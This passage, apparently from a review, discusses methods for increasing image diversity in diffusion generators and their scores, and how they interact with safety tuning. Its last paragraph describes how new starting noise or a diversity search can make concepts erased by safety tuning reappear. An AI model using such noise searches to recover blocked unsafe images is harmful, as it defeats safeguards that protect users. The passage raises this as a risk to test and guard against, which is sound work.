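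However, its effect depends on the generator. For Qwen-Image, the Vendi score rose only from 3.50 to 3.65. Bhat and colleagues also show why any diversity score should be reported with a measure of prompt match. In their tests, the noisy-prompt method CADS reached a Vendi score of 7.31 out of 8, but its CLIPScore fell from 32.4 to 18.1 because the pictures largely failed to match the prompt. With feature self-guidance, CLIPScore was 32.1.

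Neither study tested its remedy on a model before and after safety tuning. Harrington and colleagues used generators retrained to work in only a few steps, and Bhat and colleagues tested several standard generators and one fast version. Their results show that these models can still draw more varied pictures than random seeds usually produce. If safety tuning has only made some safe modes rare, the same remedies might bring them back. They can't help if the network no longer draws those modes, and they don't specifically correct unfair representation of people. Bhat and colleagues warn that their method may inherit the base model's biases.

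The same search might also bring back unsafe images. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that new starting noise alone can make an erased concept reappear. A search for noise that produces unusual pictures could find those cases more often than chance, because an unsafe image differs from its safe neighbours and raises the diversity score. Adding a safety detector to the quality score could reduce this risk, but developers would need to repeat the safety tests with the remedy switched on, using a different detector.
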